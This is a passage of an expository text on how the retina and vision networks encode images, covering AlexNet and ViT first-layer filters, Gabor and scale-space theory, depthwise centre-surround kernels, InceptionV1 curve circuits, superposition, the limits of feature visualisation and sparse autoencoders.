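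Wu and colleagues used a method that makes the decoder's own contribution easier to see. It searches for the image that best fits two models combined. One gives the probability of the recorded spikes for any image. The other, a network trained to remove noise from photographs, favours images that look like photographs. They scored the results with MS-SSIM, which compares local structure at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. Across four recordings, one of them with 691 cells, the method scored 0.652 to 0.685, against 0.575 to 0.624 for linear decoding. When they replaced the denoising network with a model that contained only the 1/f spectrum, the scores fell to between 0.565 and 0.612, slightly below linear decoding in every recording. The improvement over linear decoding therefore depends on a detailed model of what photographs look like, and some of the sharper edges may come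 from that model rather than from the spikes.

Experiments with flashed photographs also understate what the retina transmits in normal viewing. A primate's eyes drift slightly even when they fixate. Wu and colleagues imitated this drift by shifting each photograph at random from frame to frame, and larger shifts gave better reconstructions over nearly the whole natural range of drift. This held even when the decoder had to infer the shifts from the spikes. With drift, changing the spike times by about 5 milliseconds damaged the reconstruction, whereas for flashed photographs the damage stayed small up to about 10 milliseconds. Part of the spatial detail is therefore in the fine timing of the spikes, which a decoder based on total spike counts cannot use.

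All these recordings come from the peripheral retina. Ganglion cells in the fovea are denser and have smaller receptive fields, so they should preserve finer detail, but recordings of comparable quality from the fovea are not yet possible. Brackbill's and Wu's reconstructions also used only the four most common cell types, which left out the types that make up the other 30 per cent of the axons. The scores compare still images, so they do not measure any information the cells carry about motion.

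## The first filters a vision network learns

The first layer of a vision network receives the picture itself, as the retina does. Its filters result from training, and nobody chooses them.

### The 96 filters of AlexNet

The standard example is AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each is 11 pixels high, 11 pixels wide and three colour channels deep, so it has 363 weights. Each filter also has a bias, a constant that the layer adds to the filter's responses before rectification.

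The filters move across the image four pixels at a time. According to Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, an image 227 pixels wide has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 filter positions in each direction, which gives 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 responses. The original paper gives the width as 224, but (224 − 11)/4 + 1 is not a whole number. Because all positions share the same weights, the layer has only 34,944 parameters. It would have more than 105 million if each position had separate weights.

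A first-layer filter has the same dimensions as a small colour picture, so we can display its weights as a picture. The filters look like noise before training, but afterwards most of AlexNet's are either grey and striped or coloured and blurry. Some of the striped filters have one light side and one dark side and respond to edges, while others have several parallel stripes and respond to gratings. The striped filters cover many angles and stripe widths. The coloured filters mostly contrast one colour with another, such as blue with orange.

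Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, split its first layer between two graphics processors, with 48 filters on each. In every training run, one half learned mostly grey filters and the other mostly coloured ones, regardless of the random starting weights. The first layers of other convolutional classifiers contain mainly the same two kinds.

A Gabor filter describes the striped ones well. It is a wave multiplied by a bell curve, so that the stripes fade towards the edges. At a pixel i columns and j rows from the centre, its weight is

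w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

u = i cos θ + j sin θ

v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

The angle θ sets the orientation, the wavelength λ sets the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and σ sets the width of the bell curve. The aspect ratio γ sets how elongated the filter is. The phase φ shifts the stripes under the curve. With φ = 0 a bright stripe runs through the centre, and with φ = 90° the border between a bright and a dark stripe does.

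These parameters also determine how selective the filter is. For example, a round filter (γ = 1) with σ equal to half a wavelength responds to a grating of the same wavelength most strongly when their angles match. The response falls to 71 per cent of this maximum when the angles differ by 15°, 27 per cent at 30°, 6 per cent at 45° and practically zero at 90°. After rectification, such a filter meets the definition of a feature detector.

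### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells with this selectivity in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. They distinguished two types. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, and only if the contrast has the right sign, such as a white bar on black. A complex cell also responds to one angle, but the bar can be anywhere in its receptive field and can be either white on black or black on white.

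Mély and Serre review the models of these cells in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*. Physiologists measure a simple cell's filter by showing the animal random noise and working out from the cell's responses how much each point of the picture contributes. A Gabor function fits the resulting weights well. The usual model of a simple cell is y = f(w · x), where w is the filter, x is the picture and f is a nonlinear function such as rectification. A unit in AlexNet's first layer computes the same thing.

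Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell adds up the signals of centre-surround cells whose centres lie along a line. AlexNet has no centre-surround stage before its oriented filters, and it doesn't need one, because two linear filters in succession are equivalent to a single linear filter. The coloured filters also have counterparts in the cortex, where red light in the centre of the receptive field excites some cells and green light around it inhibits them. Other cells respond in opposite ways to blue and yellow.

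A standard model of the complex cell, the energy model, combines two simple cells whose stripes lie a quarter of a wavelength apart. If a grating of the preferred kind has moved by an angle ψ, where 360° is one full wavelength, the two filters give A cos ψ and A sin ψ. The complex cell squares the responses and adds them:

(A cos ψ)² + (A sin ψ)² = A²

With A = 1 and a shift of 30°, the responses are 0.87 and 0.50, and their squares add up to 1. Swapping light and dark changes the responses to −0.87 and −0.50, but their squares still add up to 1. The two simple cells together therefore preserve the position of the stripes, which the complex cell discards. AlexNet's first layer contains only the simple type. Some convolutional networks build units that resemble complex cells in their second layer by combining first-layer filters of opposite sign.

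The Gabor function fits well, but it only describes the shape of a filter, and other functions fit too. Mély and Serre note that derivatives of a Gaussian, which have one or a few stripes, match the receptive fields of cortical cells very well. A filter's shape is therefore not enough to determine why cells or networks develop it.

### Why the filters are local and oriented

The simplest efficient-coding calculations use only the power spectrum of natural scenes, which is similar in all directions, so they produce round, centre-surround filters. A theory must use some other property of images to produce oriented filters.

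In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparseness is enough. They looked for a dictionary of small patterns φ₁, φ₂, … from which one could build any patch of a photograph while using only a few patterns at a time. Their objective was to minimise

E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

Here I(x) is the brightness of the patch at pixel x, and aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in it. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt patch. The second term penalises the use of patterns through a function S, such as the absolute value, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure alternates between finding the best amounts for each patch with the dictionary held fixed and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field ran it on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. The objective has no term for edges or orientation,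 but the dictionary came to consist mostly of small striped patterns at different places, angles and scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

A row of four pixels shows the effect of the penalty. Subtracting the average from the row 10, 10, 50, 50 leaves −20, −20, 20, 20. A dictionary that contains the step (−½, −½, ½, ½) rebuilds this exactly as 40 times that pattern. A dictionary of smooth cosine waves also rebuilds it exactly, but uses 37.0 of one wave and 15.3 of another (ignoring signs). If the penalty is the sum of absolute values, it is 40 for the step and 52.3 for the waves, so it favors the step. A penalty on the squares could not separate them, because the squares add up to 1,600 in both cases, as they do for any four patterns of unit length at right angles to each other. If the row were a single smooth wave, the cosine dictionary would have the lower absolute-value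 penalty. Photographs consist largely of even surfaces with borders between them, so patterns that resemble edges give a lower penalty on average.

AlexNet's loss doesn't reward sparseness or reconstruction, so this explanation does not apply directly. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained networks only to tell two kinds of artificial image apart. Every first-layer unit could use the whole image, but the units still developed small local filters. This result depended on structure in the images beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels, the same kind of structure that the sparse penalty exploits. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives equations for how a single unit becomes local during such training. Both papers concern locality, which is only one part of a Gabor filter's shape.

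Scale-space theory reaches similar filters from symmetry, without any training or image statistics. It starts from requirements on the first stage of a vision system. The stage should be linear, treat all positions alike, and be able to blur the picture to any scale without creating structure that was not there before. In the simplest version it should treat all directions alike too. Blurring in two steps should also give the same result as blurring once by the combined amount. Requirements of this type lead to the diffusion equation, which also describes the spread of heat:

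∂L/∂s = ½ (∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²)

L is the blurred picture and s is the amount of blur. The solution is the original picture filtered with a Gaussian of variance s. Edges show up in the derivatives of L, and taking a derivative of the blurred picture is the same as filtering the original with a derivative of the Gaussian. The Gaussian's first derivative has one bright side and one dark side, like the edge filters in AlexNet. Two of these filters are enough to compute the derivative at any angle, because the derivative in direction θ is cos θ times the horizontal derivative plus sin θ times the vertical one.

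The symmetry argument would explain why networks trained on different tasks learn similar filters, since its requirements don't depend on the task. But it only identifies a family of suitable filters, so it can't be used to predict which of them a particular network will learn.

The training objective matters in practice. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels, by repeatedly clustering the images by their features and training the network to predict each image's cluster. On raw colour images, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the images first passed through a Sobel filter, a fixed filter that computes differences in brightness. Training on photographs therefore often produces oriented grey filters, but not always.

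### Centre-surround kernels in depthwise networks

Each of AlexNet's filters compares neighbouring positions and mixes the colour channels at the same time. Many newer convolutional networks separate these two operations. A depthwise convolution applies one small filter, or kernel, to each channel separately. A pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. For C channels and kernels k pixels wide, an ordinary layer needs k²C² weights and the separated version needs k²C + C². With C = 96 and k = 7, the ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and the separated version has 13,920.

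The separation also makes the weights easier to interpret, because one kernel in a depthwise layer does all the spatial filtering for its channel. In an ordinary layer beyond the first, a unit applies a different slice of weights to each of perhaps hundreds of input channels and sums the results, and a single slice need not form a recognizable pattern.

In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) compared the kernels of depthwise and ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They sorted each network's kernels into three clusters. In the depthwise networks, one cluster contained kernels with a bright centre and dark surround, like the retina's ON cells, another contained the reverse, like its OFF cells, and the third contained everything else. The kernels of ordinary networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50 showed no visible pattern. The team fixed the number of clusters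 at three because it expected this division, so the result shows that centre-surround kernels are common but not how many kinds there are.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) answered that question with a larger analysis, *Unveiling the Unseen*. They collected more than a million kernels for each of two sizes, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, and trained an autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number and rebuild it from that number. Varying this number produced a continuous series of kernel shapes, in which they marked ten recurring patterns by eye. These were centre-surround kernels, their first and second derivatives, and cross-shaped kernels, each in positive and negative form. They counted a kernel as classified if it was close enough to any shape in the series.

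By that criterion, they classified 97.3 per cent of the 7 by 7 kernels in a small ConvNeXt V2 network, 95.2 per cent in the original ConvNeXt, 80.7 per cent in HorNet and 56.6 per cent in ConvMixer. The criterion is fairly loose. It accepts a correlation of 0.7 between a kernel and its nearest shape, so the shape may account for only half of the variation in the kernel's weights. Chance matches should still be rare, because the correlation between two random kernels of this size is typically about 0.14. The original ConvNeXt learned from labels, while ConvNeXt V2 first learned to fill in missing parts of images, so these shapes do not depend on one objective.

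*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduced the collection to eight kernels. A search replaced the kernels of a trained ConvNeXt V2 with rescaled copies of a few candidate shapes, then removed the least useful candidates one by one. Accuracy stayed stable until fewer than eight remained. The paper also reports that networks whose depthwise kernels were frozen copies of these eight reached over 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. An ordinary small ConvNeXt V2 reaches 83.0 per cent.

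*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) tests whether the eight kernels have the shapes that scale-space theory gives. In the first derivative of a Gaussian, the weights (ignoring their signs) have twice as much variance across the edge as along it, whatever the filter's width. Two of the learned kernels look like such derivatives, with ratios of 2.08 and 2.05. Four others look like a slightly blurred difference between neighbouring pixels, the −1, +1 filter of the six-pixel row. The weights of a plain difference centre half a pixel from the middle of the kernel, and in these four the distance is close to that, at 0.56 to 0.69 pixels. Of the remaining two, one is a plain blur and the other sharpens the picture by subtracting each pixel's surroundings from it.

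When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned kernels with eight idealised ones from the theory, the network classified ImageNet almost as well as before. This is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance, because the theory predicts specific weights and the experiment tested how well the network performs with them. The theoretical derivation covers only the first layer of a vision system, so its success in deeper layers is an experimental finding.

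The comparison with biology is weaker than the shapes suggest. All eight kernels either line up with the rows and columns of the pixel grid or have no orientation, whereas AlexNet's filters and simple cells cover many angles. The order also differs. The first layer of each network, which *Unveiling the Unseen* left out, is an ordinary convolution that learns filters resembling Gabor filters. The centre-surround kernels come after it, whereas centre-surround cells come first in the visual system. Each kernel's input is a map of features that earlier layers have computed, so a centre-surround kernel in a late layer might compare the amount of fur at one place with the amount around it.

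The same shapes appear in all layers, including the deepest. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that filters become more specialised with depth. The depthwise kernels do all the spatial filtering in a ConvNeXt block, so any specialisation must come largely from the pointwise steps, which determine the features that each kernel receives.

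Setting centre-surround kernels before training can also help a network. In *Neural Echos*, starting training from such kernels instead of random ones raised ImageNet accuracy by up to about two percentage points. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) computes ON and OFF kernels from a formula and does not train them. According to Babaiee and colleagues, fixed kernels of this kind improve a network when used alongside learned ones, particularly if the lighting changes or the images are noisy.

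### The patch embedding of a transformer

A vision transformer has a simpler first step. ViT-B/16, a widely used medium-sized model, treats the 768 colour values of each 16 by 16 patch as a vector x and computes the patch token

z = Ex + b

Training adjusts the constants b and the matrix E, which has 768 rows and 768 columns. Each row of E has one weight for every colour value in the patch, so it is a filter 16 pixels wide that can be displayed as a picture. The step is a convolution whose filters move 16 pixels at a time, so the patches never overlap, and no rectification follows it.

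Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, displayed the main patterns shared by the trained filters of a larger model. These included smooth gradients, gratings and colour contrasts, similar to what convolutional networks learn. Together, the patterns could serve as building blocks for the detail within a patch.

The shape of an individual filter matters less in this transformer than in AlexNet. AlexNet rectifies each filter's output separately, so the individual filters determine what the next layer receives. The transformer's next layer begins with more matrices, which can recombine the 768 numbers in any proportions. If we mixed the rows of E reversibly, the later matrices could largely undo the mixing.

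### What the counts allow

The size of each layer's output sets a first limit on how much of the picture it can preserve.

| First step | Values in the image | Values after the step |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 96 filters | 154,587 | 290,400 |
| AlexNet, filters and pooling | 154,587 | 69,984 |
| ViT-B/16 (token of 768 numbers) | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| ViT-S/16 (token of 384 numbers) | 150,528 | 75,264 |

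AlexNet's first layer outputs nearly twice as many values as it takes in, so before rectification the output could contain the whole picture, depending on the filters. If all 96 filters were identical, the output would still be large but nearly useless.

Rectification can leave fewer nonzero responses than there are pixel values. If biases are ignored, a picture and its negative, in which every pixel departs from the average by the same amount in the opposite direction, produce responses of opposite sign. The two pictures therefore have at most 290,400 positive responses between them, so one of them has at most 145,200, fewer than its 154,587 pixel values. Some combination of slight pixel changes must then leave all of that picture's positive responses unaltered. If the changes are small enough, the negative responses stay negative and rectification still turns them into zeros, so two different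 pictures give the same output.

Filters in exact pairs of opposite sign would not avoid this limit. Each pair preserves one response with its sign, so 48 pairs at 55 × 55 positions preserve 145,200 numbers. The shortfall is at least 9,387 values, or 6 per cent of the picture, and may hardly affect photographs because their neighbouring pixels are so similar. The pooling step that follows is more restrictive, because it leaves fewer than half as many numbers as the picture had.

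These counts treat each pixel as a number that can take any value. Real pixels have 256 levels, and a response usually has many more. Having fewer responses than pixel values rules out a complete copy of every possible continuous picture, but every actual photograph might still give a different output.

ViT-B/16 maps the 768 values in a patch to 768 outputs, so E is square. If E has full rank, meaning that none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others, it has an inverse, and x = E⁻¹(z − b) recovers the patch. Almost every square matrix has full rank, including one filled with random numbers. The smaller ViT-S/16 reduces the 768 values to 384, so it loses at least half of the dimensions of a patch.

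Even a full-rank E may not give a usable copy, because it may shrink some patterns so much that small errors swamp them. Suppose a layer turns two pixels into their average and one hundredth of their difference. Pixels of 50 and 10 give 30 and 0.4. An error of 0.1 in the average changes each restored pixel by 0.1. The same error in the second number turns 0.4 into 0.5, and the restored pixels become 55 and 5. The singular values of E are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks 768 independent patterns in the patch, and the patterns with the smallest values are the ones at risk. A display of the main patterns in the filters, like the one by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, leaves out these weak patterns.

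An experiment with random filters shows that a transformer can work from a scrambled copy. In 2021 Xinlei Chen, Saining Xie and Kaiming He were training vision transformers without labels and found that the patch embedding made training unstable. They froze it at its random starting weights and trained only the later layers, which made training steadier and raised accuracy slightly. They pointed out that a random matrix of this size should preserve the information in a patch. Its filters look like noise and detect nothing in particular, so the later layers had to find all the features.

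Pictures rebuilt from later layers set a lower limit on how much of a picture a trained patch embedding preserves, because those layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the patch tokens do. Singh and colleagues reached 29.13 dB, a typical pixel error of about 3.5 per cent of the brightness range, so their transformer's patch embedding preserves enough of a photograph to rebuild it at least that accurately.

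## How convolutional networks build detectors for curves and shapes

Beyond the first layer, a unit's weights are hard to interpret without knowing what each input channel responds to. Researchers have worked this out most thoroughly for InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier that Google built in 2014.

Most of the work on how convolutional networks detect curves and shapes dates from 2020 and 2021, when a group around Chris Olah at OpenAI spent thousands of hours examining single units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that units, or directions in a layer's activity, respond to properties of the image that people can name. The second is that the weights between these features form "circuits" that people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different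 networks.

### The first 1,056 units

The group sorted every unit in InceptionV1's first five layers into families by hand.

| Layer | Units | Some of the main families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Gabor filters (44%), colour contrasts (42%) |
| 2 | 64 | edges regardless of exact position (14%), broader colour contrasts |
| 3 | 192 | lines (25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | 256 | fine detail beside smooth areas (6%), curves, small circles, triangles |
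| 5 | 480 | object boundaries (8%), larger curves (2%), fur, early head detectors |

Filters in the second layer cover a single position, so its units can only combine channels. Some add up Gabor filters of similar angle and opposite sign, and so resemble complex cells. Filters in the third layer span three by three positions. A unit there can detect a line by combining edges of the same angle in a row, or a tiny curve or corner by combining edges whose angle changes from place to place.

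The fourth and fifth layers each have four parallel branches with different filter sizes, and the network places their channels side by side. Some circuits in these layers are very simple. For example, a detector for black-and-white areas has almost only negative weights, which come from units that respond to colours. It therefore computes roughly max(b − c₁ − c₂ − …, 0) and is active when no colour is present. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen unexpected units in the fourth layer, which respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smoothness on the other. This pattern often marks the border between an object in focus and a blurred background, and boundary detectors in the fifth layer combine it with edges and changes of colour.

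These families are partly a matter of judgement. The group studied some units for months and others for a few minutes, and it regards many of the families as convenient labels. Many units in the fifth layer fit no simple description. Automatic labelling is not a safe substitute because it is limited to a fixed list of concepts. One such method matched a fifth-layer unit to "cat", but the unit appears to respond to whiskers that point left.

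The sizes of the layers don't show how much information about the image is preserved. For an image 224 pixels wide, the fifth layer outputs 28 × 28 × 480 = 376,320 numbers, two and a half times as many as the image contains. But these are all computed from the pooled output of the third layer, which has 28 × 28 × 192 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the image.

### Ten curve detectors

Ten of the 480 units in the fifth layer respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Researchers chose to study these units closely because curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and because a computer can draw curves to specification.

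One test is activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, which searches for the image that excites a unit most:

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's response to image x, often averaged over all positions, and R(x) is a penalty on noisy images. The search starts from random noise. At each step it computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the expression in brackets, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. For the ten units, the search always produced curves, even when the group added a term that rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, since the search added everything in the picture to raise the response. The search does not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

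On ImageNet, unit 379, which the group studied most closely, responds in about 11 per cent of cases. The images that activate it most strongly contain curves at the expected angle, but many of them show clocks, so these images alone could suggest a clock detector. Nick Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 images as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or neither, without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses were almost all to curves, and weaker ones were associated with imperfect curves. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's activity across the whole dataset when images are weighted by response strength. The group attributes the remainder to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed. This is plausible, but it leaves the evidence that the unit detects only curves much better for strong responses than for weak ones.

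Rotating a photograph that excites one of the ten units gradually lowers that unit's response and raises the response of the unit for the next angle. The units therefore respond to the same shape at different angles.

Drawn curves allow finer control of the stimulus. The most effective ones produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and changes in brightness, colour or whether the shape is filled in hardly affect them. They also respond to corners, most strongly when the corner resembles the preferred curve. In the same experiment, though, barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed a response by several standard deviations.

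### From edges to a curve

In a small model, a curve unit can detect an arch by combining the outputs of edge units. From left to right, the outline of an arch rises, runs level, then falls, for example at angles of 30°, 0° and −30°. At each of these three places, the curve unit receives input from an edge unit with the matching angle, with a weight of 1. It also receives input, with a weight of −1, from a −30° edge unit on the left and a 30° edge unit on the right, which would be active for a curve that bends the other way. The curve unit then adds a bias of −1 to the weighted sum and rectifies the result.

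Suppose each edge unit is as selective for angle as the round Gabor filter described earlier, whose response falls to 71 per cent of its peak when the angle is off by 15° and to 27 per cent at 30°.

| Shape | Angles at the three places | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred arch | 30°, 0°, −30° | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 1.99 |
| Flatter arch | 15°, 0°, −15° | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 2.32 | 1.32 |
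| Tighter arch | 45°, 0°, −45° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Arch turned by 15° | 45°, 15°, −15° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 2.09 | 1.09 |
| Arch turned by 30° | 60°, 30°, 0° | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0°, 0°, 0° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | −30°, 0°, 30° | −0.99 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

The unit tolerates a change of radius better than a change of angle, because a flatter or tighter arch still matches perfectly in the middle and nearly matches at the sides, whereas turning the arch worsens the match everywhere. If the edge units respond regardless of which side is dark, so does the curve unit. This tolerance makes the unit's output ambiguous on its own, since a value of 1.09 could come from an arch turned by 15° or from a fainter arch at the right angle.

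InceptionV1 follows the same principle in more steps. Gabor filters feed line detectors, which feed small curve detectors in the fourth layer, which in turn feed the ten larger ones. In the five by five grid of weights connecting an early curve unit to a later one with the same angle, Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. Early units with the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred angle of each of the ten units, so understanding one circuit largely explains the other nine.

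If this reading of the weights is right, researchers should be able to set them by hand, without training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did this with a short program that filled in about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of units across five layers. The artificial units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, over a range of radii and angles. They were less robust to colour and texture, so the handwritten circuit captures how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve but only part of how it ignores other properties of the image.

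Later layers use the curve units to build detectors for circles, spirals and the rounded surfaces of solid objects. Detectors for more complex shapes follow similar rules. To detect dog heads, InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of units over three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in a further layer add the two together and respond to a head facing either way. Experiments on a related unit, which detects right-facing heads with necks, showed that the network relies on such features, because removing the unit made InceptionV1 misclassify animals that faced right.

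### Units with several meanings

The ten curve units are about 1 per cent of the units in the survey, and the group chose them because they looked promising, so they aren't enough to show that a whole layer consists of feature detectors. Some units are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. A unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious feature in common. Activation maximisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate patterns.

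Olah and colleagues traced one way such units arise. In one layer, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, and that layer has no matching car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

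For example, one unit might respond to one breed of dog and a second unit to another breed, while both respond to cars.

| Picture | First unit | Second unit | First breed: max(u₁ − u₂, 0) | Second breed: max(u₂ − u₁, 0) | Car: max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second breed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both breeds together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

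The next layer can easily recover all three features as long as they appear one at a time. A picture of both breeds produces the same activity as a car, so the scheme works only if such pictures are rare. Because neither unit detects just one kind of object, the search for feature detectors has to include directions in a layer's activity as well as single units.

### What optimised images and human readers can establish

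Activation maximisation supplied much of the evidence for the families in the survey. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can make it produce almost any picture. They replaced a unit F, which might respond to feathers, with a unit A that behaves like F on photographs but like some other unit D during the search. The circuit needs a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during the search. With a large constant k,

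B = max(D − kE, 0)

C = max(F − k(1 − E), 0)

A = B + C

For a photograph, E = 1, which forces B to zero, so A equals F. During the search, E = 0, which forces C to zero, so A equals D. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a variant of the method, they could make the search produce the Mona Lisa.

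Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, since that is what Olah's group had studied. They took images optimised for units in the last layer, which each represent a known class, and compared the activity these images caused in earlier layers with that caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. An image optimised for "cat" therefore excites the "cat" unit largely through activity that photographs of cats don't produce. The experiment did not test images optimised for units in the early layers, where there are far fewer steps in which such a difference could arise.

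Optimised images are also limited in principle, because two units can share the same most exciting image, say a perfect curve, while one responds to fur at a tenth of its maximum and the other at nine tenths. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest responses guarantees no better prediction for other images than guessing halfway between the two values. This worst-case result concerns only the optimised images. The case for the curve detectors also rests on tests using drawn curves, photographs and weights, which cover the responses between the extremes.

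Researchers have tested few other units this much, so it matters how well people can understand an ordinary unit from a handful of pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that excite a channel strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new photographs excites it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing optimised images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With one example instead of nine, the scores fell to 65 and 73 per cent. Participants did not score significantly better on channels that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret than on random ones, so the published examples seem fairly typical by this measure.

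The measure is lenient, however, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's responses. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, including transformers. With photographs as examples, people again chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, but scores dropped sharply when the two photographs differed less in how strongly they excited the unit. A high score also doesn't prove that a unit has one meaning. If the examples for the cat-and-car unit include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly match a new car to the cars among them.

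Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the networks they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters. The largest, a ConvNeXt, had 89 million, and some networks had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers had expected larger networks to be easier to interpret, since more units leave less need for superposition.

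### Sparse autoencoders

If features correspond to directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It is the idea that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of photographs, now applied to the activity inside a network. If x is the list of responses at one position in the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

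x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(wᵢ · x + cᵢ, 0)

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's activity, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of it that is present. Training adjusts the directions, the weights wᵢ and the constants to minimise

‖x − b − Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Like Olshausen and Field's objective, this one balances an error term against a sparseness penalty, whose strength here is λ. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, so many different sums of directions could reproduce the same activity, and the penalty favors sparse sums.

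In the example with two breeds of dog, a car produces the activity (1, 1). A dictionary with only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents this as one of each, at a penalty of 2λ. With a third direction of length 1, (0.71, 0.71), it can represent the same activity as 1.41 of that direction alone, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to create a separate direction for cars if they are common. But a photograph of both breeds produces the same activity as a car, so the new direction can't distinguish the two.

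Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers of the survey, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of units they described. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favoring those where the layer was very active, because most positions show background and cause little activity. In the fourth and fifth layers, Gorton used one branch each, which loses few curve detectors because nearly all of them are in one branch. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of work from 2021, all 30 curve-related features of the fifth layer are in its branch with five by five filters, which has a fifth of the layer's units.

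The ten curve units leave gaps between their preferred angles. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features on drawn curves and found that some closely match the known units and others fill several of the gaps. Researchers who examined units one at a time had missed the detectors that fill the gaps because no single unit represents them.

The autoencoders also split units with mixed responses into separate features. One second-layer unit that the survey could not classify contributes to features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and edges. A fifth-layer unit that responds to boundaries with fur on one side contributes to two features, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries of fur.

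In a third case, a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles split into one feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. In these, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger. This is what one would expect if the third feature were an error, but it also means that the features found depend on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton describes the work as an early report that relies on examples. It shows that hidden curve detectors exist, but not what share of a layer's activity they make up.

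*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a version of the method that fixes the number of active features instead of penalising their total activation. It reports progress in explaining why related features gather in one branch, and gives examples of single features spread over several layers.

### One ring instead of many detectors

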